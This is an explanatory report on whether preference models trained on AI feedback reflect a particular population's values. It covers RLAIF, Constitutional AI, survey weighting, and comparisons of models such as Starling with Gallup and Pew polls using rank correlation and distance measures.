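# Whether preference models trained on AI feedback encode the values of a specific population

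## Preference models, AI feedback and what it means to reflect a population

A preference model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score that predicts how much a judge would prefer that answer to others. Many papers call it a reward model. Developers use preference models to train language models, the systems that generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model produces answers, the preference model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as replying tactfully to a grieving user.

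Preference models learn from comparisons in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. At first the raters were usually paid workers. Since 2022 developers have also used language models as raters, and the comparisons these models make are called AI feedback. AI feedback is cheap and fast, but it makes it harder to tell whose values the scores reflect. Human raters can report their age, country and politics, while a language model has none of these. Yet it learned from text that people wrote, may have been trained on other people's ratings, and applies instructions that some group of people drafted. Its choices might resemble the opinions of Americans, university graduates, the developer's own staff, or no identifiable group.

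### From two answers to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the standard procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons and train a preference model on them. Finally, they let the language model, called the policy at this step, generate answers and optimize it against the preference model's scores. AI feedback changes only who makes the comparisons.

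The AI labeler, the language model that makes the preference labels, can give its preference as probabilities instead of a written opinion. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave their labeler an introduction to the task, sometimes a few worked examples, then a text with two candidate answers, and finally a phrase prompting it to name the preferred one. They took the probabilities that the labeler assigned to "1" and "2" as the next word and rescaled them to add up to one, which gave a soft label such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. Language models tend to favor an answer for its place in the list, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

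Thousands of such labels have to become a single scale. Most developers use a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out for language models. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the probability that A wins against B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

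Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the implied preferences, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73. A score therefore means nothing by itself, and anyone who wants to infer opinions from a preference model has to compare scores for answers to the same question.

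Developers usually build the preference model by taking an existing language model (the base model, in this report) and adding a layer that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network so that the formula gives the recorded choices a high probability. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the winner. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if it picked B. With a soft label of 0.6 to 0.4, the penalty is smallest when the two scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41.

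The same gap of 0.41 results when a labeler is 60% sure of A every time and when six raters out of ten firmly choose A while the other four firmly choose B. The scores don't distinguish these cases, so a preference model of this kind can represent a population's average preference on a question without containing any information about who in the population disagreed.

Training the policy distorts the balance further. Training maximizes the score of each answer minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, scaled by a coefficient β. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e raised to the power r/β, where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equal chances, β is 0.1, and A scores 0.41 higher than B, which corresponds to a 60–40 preference. The trained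 policy will then answer A about 98 times in 100. This is one good reason to keep evidence about preference models separate from evidence about the chatbots trained on them.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model. DPO scores an answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The trained policy therefore contains an implicit preference model, which a researcher can recover only by computing those ratios.

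### Constitutional AI, RLAIF and current practice

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced AI feedback for this purpose in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harm without paying people to label harmful text. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. For each pair of answers, they drew one principle at random and had a language model choose the answer that fitted it better. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

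The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so any likeness to a population could have come from either part of the data. The human comparisons came mostly from workers on Upwork and MTurk, two online marketplaces for paid tasks. Nobody had chosen these workers to represent a wider public.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with the same procedure using human feedback (RLHF). They trained policies on each kind of label and had human evaluators judge the output. Evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries to those of a baseline model 71% of the time and the RLHF summaries 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither method won in direct comparisons. RLAIF did better on harmlessness, with evaluators rating 88% of its answers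 harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF.

The AI labeler also agreed with human annotators on 78% of the summary comparisons, while earlier work had put agreement among the annotators themselves at 73 to 77%. This doesn't establish that AI feedback carries human preferences faithfully. For the summaries, the researchers kept only pairs on which the annotator had felt confident, which probably raises the figure, and the best agreement on helpfulness and harmlessness was lower, at 69% and 72%. Agreement on summaries also fell to 63% when the smallest model in the same family did the labeling. Most importantly, the annotators were not a sample of any defined public, and most people can agree on what makes a summary of a forum post good. The experiment shows that AI feedback could replace those annotators on those tasks with little or no loss in rated quality. It doesn't show whose values the labels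 reflect when people disagree, and the researchers warned that an off-the-shelf labeler's biases could pass into the preferences and grow in the trained policy.

Anthropic has since come to use AI feedback routinely, alongside human feedback. When it published a new constitution in January 2026, it stated that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report released the following month, lists both human feedback and AI feedback among the training methods. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes the later training stages as aiming for behavior that aligns with the constitution's values, and it still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of paid workers. For the models it released in September and October, Anthropic (2026) named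 the same aim and included synthetic data from other models among the training material. None of these descriptions of training data gives the proportions, so an outsider cannot work out how much of Claude's training signal comes from human judgments and how much from a model's reading of the constitution.

Other developers disclose less about AI feedback. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from late 2025, lists human-preference data among the material for the later training stages, and Google (2026) repeated the phrase in a summary of Gemini's training data. OpenAI trains its models towards a public document called the Model Spec, which is similar in role to a constitution. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that different aspects of behavior often need different training techniques, but it doesn't state how much of the labeling OpenAI leaves to models.

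The form of AI feedback is also changing. The current edition of Lambert's textbook has a section on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model uses to grade answers to a single prompt. Lee and colleagues had already tried having the labeler rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training and using the rating directly as the reward. That method has no preference model to examine, so findings about preference models apply to it only by analogy.

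### Four routes for a population's values

When a preference model does lean towards some group's opinions, the lean can have entered at four places.

Pretraining text is the most diffuse influence on an AI labeler's choices. A labeler deciding what a polite and friendly person would say draws its idea of politeness from the books and web pages it was trained on. In the main Constitutional AI experiments, the labeler was a pretrained language model with no training on human ratings, so its pretraining text, the principles and a few worked examples determined its choices. Such text gives more weight to people who publish a lot online.

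Many labelers have also gone through preference training, so the people whose ratings shaped a labeler influence every label it makes. In one variant, Bai and colleagues had the labeler reason step by step before choosing, using a model already trained on crowdworkers' helpfulness ratings. But a rating may reflect the employer's guidelines as much as the rater's own values. In Anthropic's earlier work, the workers had rewarded evasive answers to sensitive questions. For the 2022 tests, the researchers told workers to prefer, among equally harmless answers, the one that engaged with the question, and the measured gap in harmlessness between two of the human-feedback models was much smaller than before. The researchers attributed this to the new instructions. The workers had also come from a different company, so the comparison is evidence that guidelines affect ratings but doesn't isolate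 their effect.

The constitution brings in the values of whoever writes it. Anthropic's first public version for Claude, from 2023, drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules by the AI company DeepMind. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledged that the selection "reflects our own choices as designers". Anthropic had arrived at many of the principles by trial and error, keeping wording that produced good behavior in training. Four of the principles had the labeler choose the answer least likely to offend people from non-Western backgrounds or from less industrialized, less rich or less capitalistic ones. A language model made these comparisons instead of people from those backgrounds, so the scores reflected its guess about what would offend them, and how good that guess was depended on the pretraining text.

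The last factor is the base model from which the preference model is built. Labels cover a limited set of prompts. On other topics, the preference model's scores depend on how it generalizes from those labels, which depends on what the base model had already learned. The labeler and the base model can be different models. Lee and colleagues labeled with the largest model in Google's PaLM 2 family and built the preference model from the smallest. A later section discusses preference models that researchers built from Llama and Gemma, two families of openly available language models, using the same comparisons for both.

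Hybrid training sets also include the direct votes of human raters, as in Constitutional AI. Human-feedback procedures can in turn use AI judgments in a minor role. For *Gemma* (2024), Google's developers fitted the preference model to pairs from human raters but used a large language model as an automatic rater when they tuned the training settings. The routes are hard to separate from outside because they overlap, and the labeler and the base model may have been trained on much the same web text. If every route leans towards educated English speakers, the scores will too, and it will be impossible to tell from the scores alone which route was responsible.

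### What "encodes the values of a population" can mean

The phrase covers three claims, and they need different evidence. Call the population P.

Often people mean resemblance, in the sense that the scores match the opinions of P better than they match the opinions of other groups. To test this, a researcher needs answers to the same survey questions from P and at least one other group, and a way to turn scores into an opinion distribution (a share for each possible answer). The second group is needed because a model can match P closely without being any closer to P than to other groups. If P splits 70–30 on a question, another group splits 60–40, and the preference model's scores translate into 65–35, the model is within five points of both groups. Any sensible model will match nearly everyone on questions where most of humanity agrees, so only questions that divide the groups can show whether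 a model is closer to one of them. There must be enough such questions for the difference to exceed the noise.

A stronger claim is that P is the source of the scores. Resemblance cannot establish this, since a preference model trained on Canadian raters might match Americans very well simply because the two publics agree on most of what the survey asked. Testing the claim takes an experiment in which the researcher changes whose views the comparisons are based on, holds the base model, prompts and training recipe fixed, and checks whether the scores move in the expected direction. A population can also be the source of scores that don't resemble its values. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers were the source of a preference for evasive answers, but that is weak evidence that they valued evasiveness in daily life, because their choices may have depended heavily on the task they were given.

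The remaining claim, about standing, is that P had a rightful say in what the scores reward. Comparing scores with surveys can't test this claim, because a developer could match a public's opinions perfectly by buying survey data, without consulting anyone. Testing it requires knowing who could take part, how the organizers selected them, whether their contributions could change the text, and who made the final decision. By these criteria, the public has a limited role in the documents now in use. Anthropic sought comments on its 2026 constitution from outside experts in various fields and from earlier Claude models. At OpenAI, any employee may propose changes to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves them; the company reports that public feedback has led to many revisions. Neither company's process gives a defined population a vote. A later section covers an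 experiment with a constitution written by members of the public.

Which claim matters depends on the use. A company that wants to know whether its assistant will annoy users in Brazil only needs evidence of resemblance. Someone trying to correct a lean needs to know its origin, or they may change the wrong part of the pipeline. Critics who object that a few firms set the values of a widely used technology are questioning those firms' standing to do so, which a close match with public opinion does not establish.

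### Reference populations, samples and weights

A claim that a preference model resembles a population is only as reliable as the survey used for comparison. Researchers first define a reference population, such as all adults living in the United States. They cannot question everyone, so they draw a sample from a sampling frame, a list or procedure that should reach every member, such as postal addresses or randomly generated telephone numbers. If each person in the frame has a known chance of selection, researchers can calculate how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. With 1,000 answers split about evenly, the margin of error is roughly three percentage points either way.

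Many surveys in AI research instead use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up with a company to take questionnaires for money. Opt-in panels are quick and cheap, but nobody knows how likely a given citizen was to be in one, and panel members differ from the rest of the population. They may well be younger, better educated, or online more often.

Weighting corrects part of the imbalance. In the simplest method, poststratification, researchers sort respondents into groups and weight each group to match its share of the population, which they know from a census. Suppose 40% of a country's adults have a degree, but a panel of 1,000 contains 700 graduates and 300 others. The survey asks whether an AI assistant should give advice on drug doses.

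| Group | Share of population | Share of sample | Weight | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 40% | 70% | 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57 | 60% |
| No degree | 60% | 30% | 0.60 / 0.30 = 2.00 | 30% |

In the raw panel, 420 graduates and 90 others agree, or 51% of the total. Reweighting the panel to match the census gives 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 30% = 42%. A preference model whose scores translated into 51% agreement would match the raw panel exactly but would be nine points above the weighted estimate.

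Weighting reduces precision. The 300 respondents without a degree now stand for 60% of the country, and by the usual approximation the 1,000 answers give only as much precision as about 700 from a sample that needed no weighting. Weighting also assumes that the people in each group who answered think like those in the same group who did not, which cannot be checked from the survey itself. If adults without a degree who never join panels agreed at a rate of 20%, while those on the panel agreed at 30%, the true national figure would be close to 36%, and reweighting by education would not correct the error. Adding variables such as age, region or party helps where they track the difference, but no set of weights can represent a group that is missing from the sample altogether.

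## A model trained on GPT-4's rankings compared with Gallup polls of Americans

One of the earliest direct comparisons between a preference model trained on AI feedback and a national survey dates from 2024 and concerns a small model called Starling. Zhu, Frick and colleagues describe how they built the model in *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, the page that accompanied its release in late 2023. They started with Llama 2 7B Chat, a chatbot from Meta, and trained it on Nectar, a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had ranked the answers to each prompt. Training on rankings extends the formula for pairs by comparing the first answer with all the others, the second with those ranked below it, and so on.

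The developers warned that the result was "likely to be biased towards GPT-4's own preference" and mentioned a preference for longer answers and certain formats, but they did not name any population. Human ratings could still have influenced Starling through Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had tuned on human feedback, and through GPT-4, which had gone through its own preference training.

### Ranking 181 countries with questions from Reddit

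Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, looked for a population whose views matched Starling's scores for statements about foreign countries. Preference models handle multiple-choice surveys badly because the answers are so short, so the researchers searched the forum r/AskReddit for phrases such as "Which Country" and "Worst Country". They found 957 questions and kept 554 after removing duplicates, purely factual questions and questions that couldn't be answered with a country's name.

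ChatGPT wrote an answer template for each question, and the researchers checked the templates. For "Which country has the best flag?" the template was "{country} has the best flag, in my opinion." The researchers filled in each of 181 countries, had Starling score every version, and ranked the countries for that question from highest to lowest score.

Of the 554 questions, 323 asked about something positive and 231 about something negative. The researchers reversed the rankings for the negative questions, so a country that scored high as the answer to "Which country has the worst cuisine?" was ranked low. They then ordered the countries by their average rank across all the questions.

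They compared this order with two polls of Americans. The polling company Gallup had telephoned 1,035 randomly selected US adults in February 2017 and asked how favorably they viewed each of 21 countries. Gallup (2023) put the same question to 1,008 adults, with a slightly different list. To measure agreement, Ryan and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a country's two ranks and n is the number of countries, then, when there are no ties,

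$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The correlation is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Starling's order correlated at 0.926 with the 2017 poll and at 0.849 with the 2023 poll. Britain, Canada, Japan and France came at or near the top of all three lists, and North Korea came last.

The correlation fell between the two polls partly because Gallup replaced the Philippines and Syria with Brazil and Ukraine, and Starling placed Ukraine much lower than Americans did. On the 19 countries in both polls, the correlations are about 0.94 and 0.91. American opinion also changed, with half of Americans viewing China favorably in 2017 but only 15% in 2023. It has kept changing since then, and in Gallup (2026), Japan and Italy lead and Canada has slipped to 80% favorable. Starling's scores are fixed, so how well they match American opinion depends on the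 year of the poll.

Starling's full ranking of 181 countries looks much stranger than its ranking of the 21 that Gallup asked about. Morocco comes first, followed by the United States, Slovenia, New Zealand and Botswana. Senegal is seventh, Canada 49th and Germany 117th. When YouGov, another polling company, asked Americans about far more countries than Gallup did, their favorite foreign countries were Australia, Canada, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Italy. Starling ranks these five between 23rd and 53rd.

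The average ranks are also closer together than the final order suggests. If Starling's scores were unrelated to country, every country's average would be near 91, the midpoint of 1 and 181. Britain averaged 67.6 and North Korea 152.1, so the scores do vary by country. But Canada, Japan and France averaged 76.1, 77.2 and 78.1, and chance in the selection of the 554 questions could easily move an average by about two ranks. The order of countries with such similar averages therefore means little.

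The inversion step may have contributed to the odd results. A model trained to penalize harmful answers might give "Botswana has the worst cuisine" a low score because the sentence is rude about a poorer country. Inverting that score would then make it count as a high opinion of Botswana. This possible explanation doesn't fit the low rankings of most central African countries. Separate rankings for the good and bad questions would help test it, but the published list combines them.

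### Whether another public would match as well

Ryan and colleagues concluded that Starling's preferences overlap strongly with US opinion and that Western preferences have significantly influenced the model. The correlation supports the first conclusion, but it can't show that Starling is closer to Americans than to anyone else, because the researchers compared its ranking only with US opinion.

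| Country (invented) | Model | Americans | Britons | Germans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Correlation with model | | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The Britons match the model as well as the Americans do, and the Germans almost as well, because all three publics like A and B and dislike E and F.

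Gallup's list has the same weakness. In 2017 it contained ten countries that most Americans viewed favorably, nearly all of them allies or partners of the United States, and eleven with mixed or poor ratings, including Iran, Syria and North Korea. A ranking that put the ten ahead of the eleven but ordered each group at random would have an expected correlation of 0.75 with the poll. Starling's correlation was higher, at 0.926, but a ranking could get most of the way from 0 to that figure just by separating countries on good terms with the West from the rest.

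Polls from other countries allow a rough version of the missing comparison. Research Co.'s *United Kingdom and Japan Most Liked Countries for Canadians* (2023) reports an online survey of 1,000 Canadian adults, weighted to the census by age, gender and region. The survey and Gallup's 2023 list have eleven countries in common.

| Country | Starling's order | Americans favorable, Gallup | Canadians favorable, Research Co. |
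|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 | 86% | 74% |
| Japan | 2 | 81% | 74% |
| France | 3 | 83% | 68% |
| India | 4 | 70% | 39% |
| Mexico | 5 | 59% | 47% |
| Germany | 6 | 80% | 72% |
| Saudi Arabia | 7 | 30% | 22% |
| China | 8 | 15% | 20% |
| Iran | 9 | 15% | 13% |
| Russia | 10 | 9% | 13% |
| North Korea | 11 | 9% | 11% |

Starling's ranking of countries correlates at 0.96 with the Americans' ranking and at 0.93 with the Canadians', while the two publics' rankings correlate at 0.94 with each other. The slightly closer match with Americans depends on Germany. Without it, both correlations with Starling are 0.98. Ranks also hide the largest disagreement in the table. Americans were 31 points more favorable to India than Canadians were, but India's rank differs by only one place.

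Starling's correlation with Australian opinion is similar. Lowy Institute's *Feelings towards other nations* (2026) includes Australians' 2023 ratings of nine countries on Gallup's list, on a scale from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest). Starling's correlation with these ratings is 0.90, compared with 0.95 for Americans' ratings of the same nine. Without Ukraine, the correlations are 0.97 for Australians and 0.95 for Americans. With so few countries, and surveys that used different methods and questions, differences of this size can't show which population Starling matches more closely.

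The best evidence for a specifically American lean is Starling's ranking of the United States, which Gallup's list omits. Starling placed it second of 181 countries, behind Morocco. Other English-speaking publics rate the United States much lower. It came 34th of 195 countries among Britons in YouGov's *North Korea languishes at the bottom of the list*, and seventh of 15 in the Canadian poll. In Ipsos' *Global Influence* (2017), 36% of Britons thought the United States had a positive influence on world affairs, while 87% thought so of Canada. Still, this is only one country, and Morocco's first place is a reason not to treat a high rank as proof of whose opinions Starling learned.

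A proper test would need people in many countries to rate the same list of countries in answer to the same question. GlobeScan's *Sharp Drop in World Views of US, UK* describes one such survey, a 2017 poll for the BBC World Service in which 18,000 people in 19 countries judged the influence of 16 countries and the European Union. Researchers could correlate Starling's ranking with the ranking from each of the 19 countries, focusing on the countries about which respondents in different nations disagree. This test would still ignore differences of opinion within each nation. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), the subject of the next section, compares preference models, including Starling, with groups inside the United States.

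### The policy kept its old ranking

Zhu, Frick and colleagues had used Starling's scores to train a chatbot. They report in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* that they started from OpenChat 3.5, which other developers had built on Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral. The preference model came from a different base model, Llama 2.

Ryan and colleagues checked whether the policy had picked up Starling's country ranking. A policy doesn't score answers, so they used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They ranked the countries by the perplexity that the Starling chatbot and eight other language models each assigned to the same answers. The rankings from models built on Llama 2 agreed closely with one another, as did those from models built on Mistral, including the Starling chatbot. The preference model's ranking correlated poorly with every language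 model's, including that of the chatbot trained with it.

That low correlation alone is weak evidence. Perplexity depends partly on how often a country's name appears in text, so two measures could differ even if the underlying leanings were alike. The comparison between OpenChat and the Starling chatbot avoids this problem because it uses perplexity for both. The country ranking hardly changed between them, even though the preference model supplied the signal for training OpenChat into Starling.

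Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts. If no prompt asks for opinions about countries, the preference model never scores an answer about them, and the policy keeps what its base model learned from pretraining text. The formula from Rafailov and colleagues, under which a small difference in scores becomes a large difference in behavior, describes the best possible policy for prompts that training covers. Real training adjusts the policy on a sample of prompts, and a bias in the preference model may have no effect if those prompts never elicit it. The explanation is plausible but untested, since Ryan and colleagues used published models rather than training their own. A direct test would add country questions to the training prompts and measure the ranking again.

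The preference model's low scores for central African and Middle Eastern countries did not noticeably affect the Starling chatbot's answers to users. The chatbot may still be biased about countries, because the ranking it inherited from Mistral may itself be biased. The risk from the preference model would be greater if a developer trained a travel assistant against it, or used it to choose among several draft answers about where to live. In the second case, the scores would affect the output directly, without any further training.

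### Opinions from seven countries

The Reddit questions concern opinions *about* countries, so Ryan and colleagues used GlobalOpinionsQA to study opinions held *by* people in different countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled this collection of 2,556 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each question, the dataset gives the distribution of opinions in every country where it was asked.

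This test examines chatbots, not preference models. The researchers present a question with its options and record the probability that the chatbot gives to each one. They compare those probabilities with a country's answers by means of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For opinion distributions P and Q, with shares p and q for each option i, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

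The alignment score is 1 minus the divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they share no answers. One question is whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. In the United States 16% of respondents called it unacceptable, in Germany 14% and in Jordan 86%. Over all four options, the American and German answers have an alignment score of 0.99, and the American and Jordanian answers 0.62. Durmus and colleagues subtract the square root of the divergence instead, which would give 0.92 and 0.38. Scores from studies that use different formulas are therefore not comparable.

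Few of the questions were asked in every country, so Ryan and colleagues kept the 245 with answers from the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They then calculated how much closer each model was to the United States than to each of the other six. This measure, called relative alignment, compares different populations, which the Gallup test did not do.

The Llama 2 base model was 0.3 percentage points closer to the United States than to Jordan, and Llama 2 Chat was 4.5 points closer. The American lead over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigeria than to the United States, while Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to the United States. The American lead over Germany and Australia didn't change significantly. Tuning thus moved the model away from Jordan, China and Nigeria, but the test doesn't show whether it moved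 towards Americans specifically or towards a group of countries that includes Germany and Australia.

Llama 2 Chat learned from human feedback, while three other chatbots in the study learned from GPT-4's judgments. Of these, Tulu 2 DPO has the same base model as Llama 2 Chat, while Zephyr and the Starling chatbot are based on Mistral. All three showed similar trends to Llama 2 Chat. The shift towards American opinion therefore also occurs with human feedback, and the experiment provides no evidence that GPT-4's judgments cause a larger shift than human judgments do.

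The shift also doesn't have to come from preference training. Developers usually train a chatbot on example conversations first, and the chatbots in the study differ in those examples too. Ryan and colleagues found that Yi-6B-Chat, which the Chinese company 01.AI fine-tuned only on example conversations, also moved away from Jordan, China and Nigeria relative to the United States. Meta never released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so nobody outside the company can tell which stage caused its shift.

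Durmus and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in an Anthropic model trained with both human feedback and a constitution. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, even though some of the constitution's principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. They also varied the amount of human-feedback training and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Ryan and colleagues compared untuned base models with finished chatbots, so the two findings could both be true if most of the shift in opinions happens before preference training or early in it.

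*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) later extended the survey test to newer chatbots, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey and respondents from 66 countries and regions. Its alignment score accounts for the order of the options, so "agree" counts as nearer to "strongly agree" than to "disagree". DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 with the United States and 0.89 with Chile, but only 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar, and it was not especially close to China.

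Liu and colleagues then added a benchmark that the earlier studies lacked. They averaged the answers of all the countries and calculated how well this average matched each one. The average matched Chile better than DeepSeek-R1 did, so the model scored high with Chile in large part because Chileans answered like the rest of the world. The average and DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about equally well. A score of 0.90 with Americans is weak evidence of an American lean, because the average of 66 publics would have scored about the same.

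## Seven preference models compared with Pew surveys of American groups

Starling's match with Gallup's polls doesn't show whether another public would have matched it equally well. *Reward Model Perspectives*, by Elle, a researcher at the University of Oxford, compares seven preference models, including Starling, with 60 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, widowed people and people with family incomes below $30,000. These comparisons can show which groups each model resembles most and whether different models resemble the same groups. Only two of the seven models, Starling and one called Ultra, appear to have learned mainly from AI feedback. All the survey respondents live in the United States, so the study can't show whether a model is closer to Americans than to, say, Canadians.

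### Pew's panel and the PRISM conversations

The survey questions come from OpinionQA, a dataset for testing language models. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built it from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from gun ownership to trust in science. Elle used 493 whose answers have a natural order, such as "a great deal" down to "not at all".

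Pew's respondents are a much better reference population than an opt-in panel. Pew recruits about 10,000 panelists by writing to a random sample of postal addresses, and it phones households without internet access or gives them tablets. Each poll in OpinionQA has about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents, and Pew supplies weights to correct for uneven sampling and nonresponse.

The 60 groups come from 12 traits, including age, region, income, religion and party, so each respondent belongs to about a dozen groups. Some groups are tiny. Hindus make up roughly 1% of American adults, so a poll of 2,500 people would include about 25 of them, and a percentage based on so few people can easily be off by 20 points. This noise tends to increase the measured distance between a group and any model, so small groups will tend to look badly represented even when they are not.

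Elle also used PRISM, a collection of 27,172 conversations in which people talked to language models and gave feedback on the answers. PRISM records similar personal details about its participants, who come from many parts of the world. Participants wrote their own prompts rather than answering a fixed list of questions, so a group's opinion distribution is harder to interpret than one from a Pew poll.

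### How scores become an alignment score

A preference model can't fill in a questionnaire, so Elle gave each model a text containing the question, the numbered options and one of the options as the answer, and recorded the score. Elle repeated this for every option to get a set of scores for the question.

Scores can be any number, while survey results are shares that add up to 100%. The softmax function converts scores into shares. If r(q, c) is the score of option c on question q, the model's share for that option is

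$$D_M(c\mid q)=\frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{r(q,c')}}$$

With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons.

One Pew question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. Suppose a preference model gives the four answers scores of 0.69, 1.39, 1.10 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 2, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 10, so the shares are 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The table compares these shares with those of two invented groups.

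| Answer | Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will definitely happen | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Will probably happen | 40% | 35% | 65% |
| Will probably not happen | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Will definitely not happen | 10% | 20% | 5% |

For questions with ordered answers, Elle followed Santurkar and colleagues in using the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. Like the score Liu and colleagues used, it therefore accounts for the order of the options.

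For N options numbered in order, let F(k) be the share of answers at option k or earlier. The distance between distributions P and Q is then

$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

The model's running totals after the first three answers are 20%, 60% and 90%, and Group A's are 20%, 55% and 80%. The gaps are 0, 5 and 10 points, which add up to a distance of 0.15. Group B's running totals are 5%, 70% and 95%, so its gaps are 15, 10 and 5 points and its distance is 0.30.

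The largest possible distance is N − 1, which is 3 for this question. Dividing by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.95 with Group A and 0.90 with Group B. Over a set of questions Q, the alignment score between model M and group G is the average

$$A(M,G)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_M(q),D_G(q))}{N_q-1}\right)$$

The answers in PRISM have no order, so Elle scored them with 1 minus the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Durmus and colleagues had done. For the robot question, this score would be 0.88 with Group A and 0.75 with Group B, well below the Wasserstein scores for the same figures, so PRISM scores can't be compared with OpinionQA scores.

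### The same arithmetic for parliaments and voters

Political scientists face a similar problem when they measure congruence, or how closely a parliament's views match its voters'. Comparing the average voter with the average legislator can mislead, since a parliament of moderates and a parliament split between two extremes can have the same average. In 2010, Golder and Stramski proposed comparing the whole distributions by adding up the gaps between the running totals for citizens and for representatives. On a numbered scale, their measure is the Wasserstein formula above.

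In *A New Measure of Congruence*, Lupu, Selios and Warner (2017) borrowed the distance from computer science under its other name, the earth mover's distance. They used it to compare voters and elites on several issues at once, and found that using the better measure affected conclusions about whether majoritarian or proportional systems bring voters and elites closer together.

The parliament analogy doesn't hold for the spread of opinion, which in a parliament comes from members who disagree. A preference model gives each answer one score, so its "spread" depends on how far apart those scores are when they go into the softmax.

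### Scores varied by model, but the order of groups was similar

Elle distinguishes absolute alignment, the size of the score, from relative alignment, the ranking of groups by how closely a model matches them. Absolute alignment depended mostly on the model. It ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia 7B when measured against all PRISM participants together. The scores on OpinionQA also varied more by model than by group.

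A model with no preferences at all can score high, so a score of 0.930 may not indicate good representation. If a model assigned 25% to each answer to the robot question, its alignment score with Group A would be 0.95, the same as in the worked example. As a human baseline for their language models, Santurkar and colleagues calculated how closely each of the 60 groups matched the American public as a whole. Every group matched it more closely than any of the nine language models did. Elle's comparison has no such baseline, so the absolute scores are difficult to judge.

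The order of the groups was more stable. For each model, Elle ranked the 60 groups in OpinionQA from best to worst match, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings for every pair of models, which averaged 0.67. Elle also ran a Friedman test, which checks whether some groups rank higher across the models than expected by chance, and got a statistic of 295.7.

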